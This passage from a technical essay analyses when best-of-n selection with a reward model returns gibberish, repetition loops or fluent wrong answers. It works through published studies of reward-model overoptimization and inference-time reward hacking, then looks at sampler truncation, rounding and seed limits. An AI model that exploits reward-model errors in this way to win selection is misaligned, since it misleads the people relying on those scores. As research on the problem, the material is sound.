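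Chen and Wang repeated sentences from English and Chinese Wikipedia up to 200 times each and measured the probability 11 open models gave to the next token of the loop. The odds of continuing rose steeply over the first few repeats, then kept rising slowly in most models. After 200 repeats, the odds for the median token were about 400 to 1 in Llama 3.2 3B and about 66 million to 1 in Gemma 2 9B. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a paper on models with some of their weights removed, shows the same pattern for a single repeated sentence, whose token probabilities quickly level off near 1.

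Another 2,048 tokens of the loop lower the string's log-probability by about 5 nats at odds of 400 to 1, and by 0.00003 nats at 66 million to 1. The true figures are higher because some tokens in a loop are less certain than the median one, but they are still tiny compared with the 14,000 nats for 2,048 independent junk tokens.

The loop also has to start, which happens often in some settings. Chen and Wang prompted models for structured output, such as tables, logs and lists, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. At temperature 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged, 24 of 360 outputs from Qwen3-4B looped until the limit, while none of the 360 from Llama 3.1 8B did. Qwen3-4B's rate is 1 in 15, or 2.7 nats, so about 15 draws would usually produce one such output. At temperature 0.6, which shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, the counts were 53 for Qwen3-4B and 40 for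 Llama. With the settings that developers recommend, loops appeared in 21% of Qwen3-4B's outputs for structured prompts but in none of its outputs for prose.

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, found similar rates on a larger scale. They collected 256,000 outputs from 16 open models, using prompts of only a few neutral words or punctuation marks and omitting the markers that normally frame a user's request. The share of outputs that repeated a phrase at least five times in a row ranged from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen models, and more than 96% of these outputs kept repeating until the token limit. These rates probably overstate looping in ordinary use, because the prompts set no task and the sampler excluded the least likely tokens.

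Reasoning models loop less as the temperature rises. On competition mathematics problems, Pipis and colleagues found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 30% of its answers when it always chose the most likely token, compared with 4% for the larger model that had generated its training data. Looping largely disappeared at high temperatures. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that models with 26 and 31 billion parameters also looped, repeating a short phrase verbatim until they reached the output limit.

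*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two families of explanation for looping. One attributes it to repetition in the training text, and the other to circuits in the trained network that copy earlier tokens. The difference matters for gibberish because a general copying mechanism would make a model likely to repeat any phrase, even one that never occurred in training. Chen and Wang's results suggest something close to this, since few of their sentences can have appeared 200 times in a row in training data.

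If so, a nonsense phrase is very improbable only the first few times it appears. At the earlier rate of 18.7 nats per token, a given phrase of ten junk tokens has a surprisal of 187 nats, and repeating it for 2,048 tokens might add only a few dozen more. A string of 2,048 unrelated junk tokens would have a surprisal of about 38,000 nats. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish for the dog story contained repeated programming identifiers, so its surprisal may be much lower than its length suggests. But even a string with a surprisal of 187 nats would take about 10⁸¹ draws to sample.

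Pipis and colleagues also showed that a model can learn to loop from training data that contains very little repetition. They trained a small model on walks through graphs. In an ordinary training example, the walk moves from the start to the first junction with probability 0.7 and returns from there to the start with probability 0.3. They replaced one example in 1,000 with a walk that only went back and forth between the start and the first junction. The change had no noticeable effect early in an output, but as the model kept going back and forth, its probability of turning back again rose toward 1.

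A perfect predictor would behave similarly. An ordinary walk completes a round trip with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while a looping one always does, so each round trip multiplies the odds that the walk is a looping one by about 4.8. The odds start at 1 to 999, reach about 2.5 to 1 after five round trips, and reach 6,000 to 1 after ten. Because one training example in 1,000 consists entirely of the loop, the predictor gives a loop of any length a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, which is a surprisal of at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

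### Getting into a junk document

The same reasoning applies to other junk. Text collected from the web includes spam, corrupted files and leftover page code, and a model trained on it learns to continue those documents too. Some of the repetitive text that Kwon and Zou collected looks like web debris, such as the links to personal Facebook and Instagram accounts that Llama models produced. As a rough picture, the model is a mixture:

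model = (1 − w) × (ordinary documents) + w × (junk documents).

In the mixture that Hewitt and colleagues describe, each token has a separate chance of being noise. Here the choice between ordinary text and junk happens once per document, so the total probability of junk is w at any length. If w is one in a million, producing some junk document has a negative log probability of 13.8 nats, whether the document has 20 tokens or 20,000.

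This is a serious objection to the typical-set argument. In the revised version of Mudumbai and Bell's paper, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai prove equipartition along each string's own path, including junk paths. Their theorem implies that a long sample of junk will have the surprisal per token that is normal for junk, but not that samples are never junk. Balasundaram and Rameshwar's theorem for text with memory doesn't cover a mixture like this, because it requires that every state can eventually lead to every other.

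The biased coin from the previous section shows how large the effect can be. If every flip has a 10% chance of tails, the negative log-probability of getting at least 500 tails in 1,000 flips is about 514 nats. If one run in a million instead uses a fair coin throughout, this drops to 14.5 nats, nearly all of which comes from the small chance of getting the fair coin. Any particular sequence of flips with 500 tails still has a negative log-probability of about 707 nats.

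In best-of-n, the prompt also affects w. A clearly worded question is strong evidence of an ordinary document, so the model would usually have to sample tokens that are improbable in context to start producing junk. *Tail Free Sampling* (2019), a blog post proposing a way to filter out such tokens, argues that a single bad one can derail the rest of the text, because the model conditions every later token on it.

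If getting into junk takes five bad tokens instead of one, and each adds 7 nats (a probability of about one in 1,100), the five together add 35 nats. The more reliably the model then continues with junk, the fewer nats the other 2,043 tokens of a 2,048-token answer add.

| Chance that each later token is junk | Total cost (nats) | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (no memory of earlier junk) | 14,148 | 10⁶¹⁴⁴ |
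| 50% | 1,451 | 10⁶³⁰ |
| 90% | 250 | 10¹⁰⁹ |
| 99% | 56 | 10²⁴ |
| 99.9% | 37 | 10¹⁶ |

In the last row, the first five tokens account for nearly all of the answer's negative log-probability, and doubling the answer's length would add only 2 nats. If the model instead has a one-in-ten chance of recovering from junk at each token, the negative log-probability grows with length again, and sampling the answer soon becomes infeasible.

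The table gives the negative log-probability of producing any junk answer. A particular junk answer is far less likely, because the model has to sample the right token each time, and the junk's randomness limits how much probability it can give those tokens. If the junk is spam with an entropy of 3 nats per token, the negative log-probability of the 2,043 later tokens in a typical spam answer is about 6,100 nats. If the junk consists of uniformly random tokens, it is about 24,000 nats.

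### Whether the cheap junk scores well

Junk text that a base model produces readily can win only if it also earns a high reward, and there are reasons to think it rarely does. At most a billion strings can have a probability of one in a billion or more, while Zhang and colleagues' search had about 10¹⁰⁴⁶⁰ strings to choose from. If reward were unrelated to probability, the best of these high-probability strings would score no better than the best of a billion random ones. For the Llama version of the reward model, the normal curve estimated from random tokens puts that score at about +0.4, far below the average of +17.48 for GPT-5's answers. The curve is only a rough guide, and about 1% of Zhang and colleagues' scrambled texts did beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

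Junk documents are different, because together they can be common even if each one is extremely rare. If a fraction f of them are adversarial, finding an adversarial one adds ln(1/f) nats to the log of the number of draws needed. If junk documents score like random tokens, fewer than about 0.4% of them would beat GPT-5's answer, which adds at least 5.5 nats. In the last row of the table, the total would then be at least 42.5 nats, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ draws. Under the same normal curve, requiring a reward of +43.78 would instead add about 2,700 nats. Getting a junk document at all could therefore account for only a small part of the total.

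Training may also lower a reward model's scores for junk that language models produce often. Preference data usually consists of answers sampled from language models, so it is likely to include this kind of nonsense, which people can then reject, but it almost never includes optimized gibberish.

Zhao and colleagues fixed their judge in a similar way. They had a model answer 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each answer, labeled it as wrong, and added these examples to a judge's training data. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted only 0.1% of the empty candidates on average, although none of them had been in its training data. But the stock openers are also a counterexample, because models produced them readily and judges rated them highly until someone trained a judge to reject them. Real solutions often begin with such phrases, which may explain both properties.

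Whether loops beat fluent answers depends on the reward they receive. On the made-up reward curve for fluent answers, gibberish scoring above +43.78 needed a probability of 7 × 10⁻¹² to compete. Loops from Qwen3-4B are about ten billion times more common than that, so they would beat the fluent answers even if only a tiny fraction of them scored that high.

A simple experiment would settle this for loops. It would draw 10,000 answers at temperature 1 to a prompt that leads to loops at the rate Chen and Wang found for Qwen3-4B, and score them all. About 670 of the answers would be loops, enough to compare their reward distribution with that of the fluent answers. If even the highest-scoring loops scored below a typical fluent answer, loops would be harmless at any n in this range.

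Junk with a log-probability of −35 nats is too rare to sample directly, but an experimenter could write or collect junk openings and place each one after the prompt. One forward pass gives the opening's probability, and sampling continuations shows what share remain junk and score above the fluent answers. Multiplying the two gives the probability of reaching adversarial junk through that opening. Summing these probabilities over different openings gives a lower bound on the total.

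A less hand-picked search could adapt the method that Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often randomly generated prompts led models to write extremely long or repetitive answers. Like multilevel splitting, their method works up to the rare event in steps, and it needed as few as 200 model runs. Their models always chose the most likely token, so all the randomness came from the prompts. For best-of-n, the search would have to keep the prompt fixed, vary the sampled answer, and raise the reward threshold among junk answers.

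## Best-of-n experiments and what wins as n grows

Researchers have found that drawing more samples in best-of-n can make the answers worse. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) reported an early case on GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems it introduced. A version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. A second model of the same size, called a verifier, learned to predict which solutions reached the right final answer. The verifier then served as a reward model, estimating the probability that a solution was correct. On new problems, picking the solution with the highest estimate worked better as the number of samples rose to 400 per problem, and worse after that.

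Cobbe and colleagues suggest that past this point the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" outweighs the benefits of search. Such solutions can be readable text with faulty reasoning. The training labels were based only on the final answer, so a solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning was labeled correct, and the verifier could learn to accept some kinds of bad reasoning.

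They also let several top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer. Voting worked best among the top 3 to 5 solutions with 100 samples and among roughly the top 30 with 3,200. Voting helps only if the highest-scoring solution is sometimes wrong while the solutions just below it tend to agree on the right answer. The mistakes at the top of a large sample must therefore have been fairly scattered across different wrong answers.

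### Measuring the decline with a second reward model

Math answers are easy to check, but most tasks need human judges, and tracking a gradual decline in quality takes many judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as true quality. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons. They then used best-of-n to select the answers with the highest proxy reward and scored those answers with the gold model.

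Drawing n fresh answers for every value of n would be wasteful, so they reused one large pool, with an estimator from the WebGPT project. Sort a pool of N answers from lowest to highest proxy reward, and pick n of them at random. The answer in position i wins if it is among the n and the other n − 1 all come from the i − 1 answers below it. Its chance of winning is

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Multiplying each gold score by this chance and adding up the results gives the average over every possible choice of n answers. With a pool of four and n = 2, the chances are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The top answer always has a chance of n/N, so when n equals the size of the pool, the estimate rests on one answer per prompt. And however often researchers reuse a pool, it can't reveal an output that it never contained.

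Gao and colleagues found that the gold score, measured from the base model's average, followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base model's average at twice that distance. They proposed this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then ran best-of-n up to 60,000, and it still fit. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their curves bent down less. Base models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

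They attribute the two constants to different kinds of error. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy reward can lower α. If the noise has the same variance as the gold score, each point gained in proxy reward raises the gold score by only half a point on average. But, like the normal errors discussed earlier, such noise never makes the gold score fall, so it can't explain β. They expect the fall to come mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy might keep rewarding length where it no longer helps.

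A weakness of this design for studying nonsense is that the gold model is also a reward model. If both models give some nonsense a high score, the experiment records it as an excellent answer.

### Declines within a few hundred draws

Newer models show the same pattern. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, drew up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and selected among them with OASST, an open reward model. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by n = 512. Accuracy also fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500, a set of harder math problems, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, a varied collection of reasoning tasks.

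Huang and colleagues used the OASST reward model with several base models on GSM8K and found that accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the selected answers' rewards kept climbing. Two small Skywork reward models did worse than OASST on GSM8K, and accuracy with them also declined at large n. They are from the same family as the models that Zhang and colleagues fooled with gibberish.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, used the gold-and-proxy design again, with many more answers per prompt than most studies. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model generated 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, about ten million in all. A reward model called AlpacaRM provided the gold scores, and the proxies had only 44 million parameters. In some training runs, the researchers added errors to 25% of the preference labels to imitate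 disagreement between human judges. Once again, the gold score rose and then fell as n grew.

In a second test, they took 60,000 answers to one prompt and deliberately made the proxy reward wrong for the highest-scoring ones, so that a higher proxy reward meant lower quality. For all other answers, the proxy reward equaled the true reward. Even when only the top 5% were affected, ordinary best-of-n fell about 10% behind a corrected method from around n = 50. At that n, at least one draw lands in the top 5% about 92% of the time, and the winner then comes from that group.

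### Why quality falls

Huang and colleagues explain the decline with two terms. The shortfall from not having drawn a good enough answer shrinks roughly as 1/n, while the loss from the rare, overrated outputs described earlier grows as ε√n, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error.

The square root arises because a reward model's error can be concentrated on rare outputs. Suppose the model overrates outputs with a total probability of 1/n by δ and scores all others exactly. Its mean squared error is then δ²/n, so if its root-mean-square error is ε, δ = ε√n. With ε = 0.02 and n = 400, the loss can reach 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

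Balancing the two terms gives a best value for n of about

(C × ln(1/ε) / ε)^(2/3)

for rewards between 0 and 1. C measures how much likelier an ideal policy would make its outputs than the base model does. With C = 10 and ε = 0.1, the result is about 38, and reducing the error to 0.01 raises it to about 280. The formula omits constant factors, so these figures are only a rough scale, but they explain how a peak can come after tens or hundreds of draws.

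Khalaf and colleagues locate the peak by looking at ranks. Let q(u) be the average true quality at rank u, where u is the rank by reward from the KL calculation. Quality can peak only where

∫ q(u) (1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

The factor 1 + n ln u is negative when the rank u is below e^(−1/n) and positive when it is above. For n = 50, the boundary is at 0.98, so increasing n slightly moves probability from the bottom 98% of answers to the top 2%. Quality stops rising when the top 2% are, on a weighted average, no better than the answers they replace.

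The theoretical model in *From Curiosity to Caution* doesn't produce a decline, because it too assumes normally distributed errors. If the errors add as much variance to the reward as quality does, best-of-n gets about 71% of the improvement that a perfect reward model would give, however large n is. The measured drop from 79.3% to 71.5% must therefore have another cause, such as errors that are worst among the highest-scoring answers.

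### How the proposed corrections work

Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much selection can raise any answer's probability. It gives each sampled answer a weight of (reward − λ)/β, or zero if the reward is below λ, with the cutoff λ set so that the weights average 1. It then goes through a fresh batch, accepts each answer with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. With enough samples, each answer's probability is its base-model probability multiplied by its weight. For rewards between 0 and 1, the weight can't exceed 1 + 1/β, which is 101 for β = 0.01. Gibberish with a total base-model probability of 10⁻³⁰ would therefore stay at about 10⁻²⁸ or below, however large n became. In Huang and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, accuracy fell as n grew under best-of-n but not under InferenceTimePessimism. Choosing β is hard because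 the best value depends on the reward model's unknown error.

Khalaf and colleagues propose stopping at the peak, which they call hedging. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a set of answers with both proxy rewards and true-quality scores, converts the rewards to ranks, and solves the equation above for n. The same idea can set the strength of selection in soft best-of-n, which picks among the n answers at random but favors those with higher rewards. They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which sets the number of samples to one plus a Poisson random variable. If proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, its KL is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average reward. Hedging needs true-quality scores from human judges or a stronger model. It avoids gibberish only by keeping n small, since it can't learn about strings that are missing from its calibration set.

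Yu and colleagues change the score by subtracting a penalty they call caution. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal state on ordinary answers from the base model, and the penalty is a multiple of the network's prediction error. When the error is large, the answer is probably unlike those the network was trained on. The table gives accuracy at n = 512. "Caution alone" means choosing the answer with the lowest prediction error and ignoring the reward.

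| Test | Reward alone | Caution alone | Reward and caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward worked best, even though the penalty network had trained only on GSM8K problems. The method depends on predicting the reward model's features. When the network predicted a randomly initialized network's output instead, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% compares caution's best accuracy at any n with the reward model's accuracy at n = 512. With both at n = 512, the gain is 9.6 percentage points, or 13%. The paper's average accuracies fall from a peak of 82.6% to 81.1%, although it describes accuracy as rising with n throughout.

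Caution would probably penalize gibberish heavily, because gibberish looks nothing like the answers the network trained on. But the corrected score is still fixed, so best-of-n still returns the highest-scoring string as n goes to infinity. Some string might earn both a high reward and a small penalty. InferenceTimePessimism avoids this problem because it limits the selection step as well as the score.

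### Readable mistakes

Yu and colleagues give an example of a wrong answer that wins. In a math problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David and twice as much as Raymond, and the task is to find the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts. The right answer is 200 − 100 = 100. The answer that OASST ranked first out of 1,000 has numbered steps and equations, but it halves David's amount instead of Sarah's and gets 50. With the penalty for unfamiliarity, it fell to 996th. On a different problem, a short, correct solution ranked 976th by reward alone and first with the penalty.

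Their other examples are similar. In one, the problem gives a total of 50 birds over two days, and a high-reward answer counts 50 on each day. The mistakes that Cobbe and colleagues print are also readable. In one problem, two people divide 100 dollars, and the 6-billion-parameter verifier selects a solution in which one of them gets 400. On the same problem, the language model without the verifier, always choosing the most likely token, begins repeating "100=100". These examples come from the ordinary setting of 100 samples, before the decline.

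All the selected mistakes are fluent exploits. Gao and colleagues mention another kind from related experiments, in which optimized models wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better. None of these papers attributes the drop in quality to gibberish.

Many BigBench-Hard questions offer only a few options, so guessing would score much higher than 1.7%. A score that low suggests that many winners gave no answer the grader could recognize. Accuracy figures alone can't show whether those winners were fluent answers in the wrong format or loops and other nonsense.

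If nonsense caused the entire fall on GSM8K, best-of-512 would have to return nonsense on at least 7.7% of problems. Best-of-512 can make any kind of output at most 512 times likelier, so at least one in 6,600 ordinary samples would have to be nonsense that beats fluent answers. For BigBench-Hard, the figure is one in 3,300. Loops and one-symbol answers can be that common, so ruling them out would require reading the selected outputs. But the strings of twenty nonsense tokens, with a total probability of 10⁻⁶², are about 58 orders of magnitude rarer than that, too rare to have contributed.

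Gibberish was even less likely in the 2021 verifier experiment, because Cobbe and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model spreads a total probability of 0.1% evenly over 50,000 junk tokens and gives nearly all the rest to one sensible token. At a temperature of 0.7, the total probability of the junk tokens drops to about one in two million.

| Experiment or estimate | n | ln n (nats) |
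|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, largest run | 512 | 6.2 |
| Khalaf and colleagues, trained proxies | 12,600 | 9.4 |
| Gao and colleagues, largest run | 60,000 | 11.0 |
| Adversarial junk document, under favorable assumptions | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 42.5 |
| Twenty nonsense tokens, 0.1% junk mass | 10⁶² | 143 |

The largest experiment would need 50 trillion times as many draws to reach even the junk document. The chance that any of the ten million answers Khalaf and colleagues scored in total is such a document is about one in 300 billion.

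Errors on ordinary text and errors on adversarial strings also need different fixes. If an exploit appears once in 500 samples and its reward is 0.5 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, it adds 0.0005 to the mean squared error. Developers can find it by reading a few hundred best-of-n winners, label it as bad, and retrain the reward model. Gibberish with a probability of 10⁻⁶² adds nothing measurable to the error and never appears among the winners. To train against it, developers would have to construct it by direct search, as Zhang and colleagues did.

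### Extending the curves to much larger n

The formula of Gao and colleagues held when they extended n from 1,000 to 60,000, but that added only about 4 nats. To see what it implies for larger n, suppose that a base model gets 60% of problems right and that accuracy peaks at 80% with n = 400. These figures determine both constants in the formula.

| n | KL formula (nats) | Accuracy from the fitted curve |
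|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60% |
| 400 | 5.0 | 80% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 77% |
| 10⁹ | 19.7 | 61% |
| 10¹² | 26.6 | 46% |
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 41.5 | 9% |
| 10⁶² | 141.8 | −295% |

Accuracy can't be negative, so the curve must fail by about 10²⁰ draws, and it could fail much earlier. Gao and colleagues interpret β as implying an unbounded loss of quality in the limit. But with finitely many strings, best-of-n eventually returns the one with the highest reward, so quality levels off at that string's quality, and the formula has no term for this levelling off.

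The fitted constants also could not contain any information about rare gibberish. If gibberish had a total probability of 10⁻³⁰, it would affect at most 6 in 10²⁶ runs of best-of-60,000. Gao and colleagues do advise caution about extrapolation, but their concern is that more capable models might deliberately manipulate the reward model.

The square-root law stops guaranteeing anything about answer quality even sooner, at n = 1/ε², where the possible loss of ε√n equals the whole range of quality. For an error of ε = 0.02, that happens at n = 2,500.

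Khalaf and colleagues offer what would be a stronger basis for extrapolation. They state a theorem that, under best-of-n, average quality either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. After seeing quality peak and fall, one could then be sure that it would never recover. But they state it for any bounded, non-negative measure of quality, and in that form it is false. Suppose that the reward model ranks answers as follows:

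- the bottom 90% are good
- those from the top 10% down to the top 0.1% are fluent exploits
- those from the top 0.1% down to the top millionth are good
- the top millionth are gibberish.

The probability that best-of-n returns a good answer is then

0.9ⁿ + 0.999999ⁿ − 0.999ⁿ.

This is 90% at n = 1, 5% at n = 50, 99% at n = 10,000 and almost zero at n = 10,000,000, so quality changes direction twice as n grows. The theorem does hold for best-of-n if quality changes direction at most once as rank increases, but no one can check this condition at ranks that the sample doesn't reach. In this example, an experiment that stopped at 50 draws would make more sampling look only harmful, and one that stopped at 10,000 would miss the gibberish 99% of the time.

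## Truncation, rounding and physical limits on the number of samples

Most of the estimates so far assume an ideal sampler, which draws each token with exactly its softmax probability and never has to stop. Most real systems discard unlikely tokens. Their random numbers also have limited precision, their software sometimes fails, and their hardware is limited.

### Truncation gives some strings a probability of zero

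Truncation removes unlikely tokens at each step and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Three rules are common:

- Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens.
- Top-p goes down the list from the most likely token and stops once the total reaches p.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most likely token's.

Suppose a vocabulary has only five tokens, and the text so far is "The cat sat on the".

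| Next token | Model | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p, fraction 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.600 | 0.706 | 0.632 | 0.601 |
| floor | 0.250 | 0.294 | 0.263 | 0.250 |
| roof | 0.100 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.100 |
| piano | 0.049 | 0 | 0 | 0.049 |
| }; | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Truncation sets the probability of each removed token to exactly zero, so no number of draws can produce a string that contains one. If the highest-reward string contains a removed token, then as n grows, best-of-n instead approaches the highest-reward string that the truncation rule allows.

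According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Claude models use top-p to avoid nonsensical outputs, typically with p set to 0.99 or 0.999. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch tested top-k with k from 10 to 200, top-p with p from 0.7 to 0.99, and min-p with fractions from 0.01 to 0.3.

They also reanalyzed the human ratings behind an earlier paper that had claimed large gains from min-p. Of 12 comparisons with other samplers, only one showed a significant gain after correction for multiple testing, and it was for quality against untruncated sampling at temperature 3. At temperature 1, the ratings showed no clear difference in quality between min-p and untruncated sampling. This would make sense if junk tokens are rare in a single sample at temperature 1 and common at temperature 3, where the token "};" in the example has a probability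 of 4.2%.

The order of truncation and temperature also matters. A high temperature can't bring back a token that the software has already removed, but applying it before truncation moves the probabilities closer together, so more tokens pass. In the example, min-p with a fraction of 0.05 removes "};" at temperature 1 but keeps it if the software first applies a temperature of 3.

### What gets past the cutoff

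Truncation keeps every string whose tokens all clear the cutoff, however unlikely the whole string is. With min-p in the example, "piano" just clears the cutoff of 0.03. A string of twenty tokens, each about as unlikely as "piano", has a surprisal of 60 nats, so best-of-n needs about 10²⁶ draws to find it. Such a string might make little sense as a whole, even though each word in it would be defensible.

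Top-p can let through much less likely tokens. The tokens ranked above the last one it admits have a total probability below p, so that last token and everything ranked below it share more than 1 − p. Since the last token admitted is the most likely of these, its probability must be above (1 − p)/V, where V is the vocabulary size. With p = 0.999 and 128,000 tokens, this minimum is 7.8 × 10⁻⁹, a surprisal of 18.7 nats. A permitted string of twenty tokens can therefore have a surprisal of up to 373 nats, the same as the single nonsense string in the earlier example.

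Whether top-p removes junk depends on how much probability the sensible tokens hold. If they hold at least 99.9%, a p of 0.999 removes all the junk. Suppose they hold only 99.8% and the model spreads the other 0.2% evenly over the junk. Top-p then keeps about half of the junk tokens to reach 99.9%, and these end up with about 0.1% of the probability. If this happens at all twenty positions and 1% of the remaining junk strings are adversarial, finding one still takes about e^143 samples. A p of 0.99 would have removed all the junk.

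A particular string from an unrestricted search is much less likely to survive. If half of the junk tokens pass at each position, independently, only about one in a million twenty-token junk strings remains possible. For strings of 2,048 tokens, the length of Zhang and colleagues' gibberish, the share is about 10⁻⁶¹⁷.

Top-k sampling always keeps k tokens at each step, even if only one makes sense. With k = 50, about 10³⁴ of the 10¹⁰² twenty-token strings can still be sampled, and some of them are nonsense.

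Finlayson and colleagues prove that a cutoff removes every token that could not occur in real text if it is set at or above their limit on the total probability of nonsense tokens. At 9.5%, the higher of the two values given earlier for that limit, the cutoff would also remove "piano" and many other reasonable words. A lower cutoff is not guaranteed to remove every nonsense token. If a model gives a bad token more probability than a good one, no cutoff can remove only the bad one.

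The cheap kinds of nonsense fare differently under truncation:

- Repetition loops pass easily, because after a few repeats the next token of the loop is usually the most likely one.
- A stock opener as a complete answer needs an end marker right after it. If the marker has a probability of one in 100,000 there, top-p will usually remove it.
- Junk documents are hard to enter but easy to continue. A first bad token with a probability of one in 1,100 fails min-p with a fraction of 0.05 whenever the likeliest token is above 1.8%. But if the text has already become so strange that the model gives all tokens equal probability, min-p keeps every one of them.

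### Rounding removes rare tokens by accident

The simplest way to sample a token is to lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and pick the token whose segment contains a random number. A 32-bit random number has about 4.3 billion possible values, spaced 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ apart. The segment for a token with a probability of 10⁻¹² is about 230 times shorter than that spacing, so it has about one chance in 230 of containing one of these values. Usually it contains none, and the sampler can never draw the token. If it does contain one, the sampler draws the token about 230 times too often.

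Many samplers instead use the Gumbel-max trick. For each token, the sampler draws a random number u between 0 and 1, computes the noise g = −ln(−ln u), and adds g to the token's log-probability. It then picks the token with the highest total. With exact arithmetic, this method picks each token with its own probability.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, showed what rounding does to this method. The largest 32-bit value of u below 1 is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, so the noise can't exceed 16.64. (With 64 bits the limit is 36.74.) A very unlikely token needs a lot of noise to win, and the cap makes this harder. They derive a formula for the resulting probabilities. For the least likely tokens in a vocabulary of size K, it multiplies the exact probability π by

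exp( −(1/π − K) / 2²⁴ ).

| Exact probability | Probability with 32-bit noise, K = 128,000 |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻³⁵ |

Rounding therefore works like a cutoff somewhere between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸. The junk tokens at 7.8 × 10⁻⁹ each fall below it. Their total probability drops from 10⁻³ to about 5 × 10⁻⁷, and reaching an adversarial string of twenty tokens takes about 295 nats instead of 143.

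Zheng and colleagues found a large effect in masked diffusion models, which start from a fully masked text and fill in the positions over many steps. The entropy of the tokens in a text, a measure of their variety, was 5.17 with 32-bit sampling and 5.66 with 64-bit sampling. When they kept the 64-bit numbers but imposed the 32-bit cap, the entropy fell to 5.12, so the cap caused the reduction.

The result carries over only in part to ordinary language models. Zheng and colleagues note that models such as Llama use a PyTorch function built on the same trick, but they found no notable loss of variety in text generated one token at a time. They attribute most of the damage in diffusion models to a separate distortion, in the order in which positions are filled, that builds up over many steps. But tokens with a probability of 10⁻⁸ have very little effect on average variety. The formula describes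 a single draw from a list of probabilities, so it should hold for an ordinary language model whose sampler uses the same 32-bit noise.

Rounding can also make nonsense more likely. If the code allows u to be exactly 0, a token with u = 0 gets noise of minus infinity and is not picked, however probable it was. With 24-bit steps, this happens to the most probable token about once in 17 million draws. If nearly all the other tokens are junk, the sampler then picks junk, even if the model gave all the junk together a probability of only 10⁻¹².

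### One seed, one answer

The random numbers usually come from a deterministic program that starts from a number called the seed. With the same prompt, settings and seed, and reproducible arithmetic, the model writes the same answer. If a system picks a new 32-bit seed for each answer, it can produce at most 4.3 billion different answers to a prompt (22.2 nats). A 64-bit seed allows at most 1.8 × 10¹⁹ (44.4 nats).

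Once every 64-bit seed has been used, more draws only repeat earlier answers. For a set of strings with total probability 10⁻⁶², the chance that any of the seeds produces a string in the set is about 2 × 10⁻⁴³. If none does, sampling will never reach the set, however large n is, even though every token in its strings has positive probability and passes every cutoff.

A system can avoid this limit by seeding once and drawing every sample from the same stream of random numbers. The stream starts to repeat when the generator has gone through all its internal states, and 128 bits of internal state allow at most 3.4 × 10³⁸ states, or 88.7 nats. Random numbers from a physical source, such as electrical noise, have no such limit.

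### Faults are a likelier source of nonsense than the far tail

A string's probability under the base model describes how often the sampler produces it only when the system works correctly. On August 25, 2025, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to some of the servers running Claude. The configuration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare in context. Some people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

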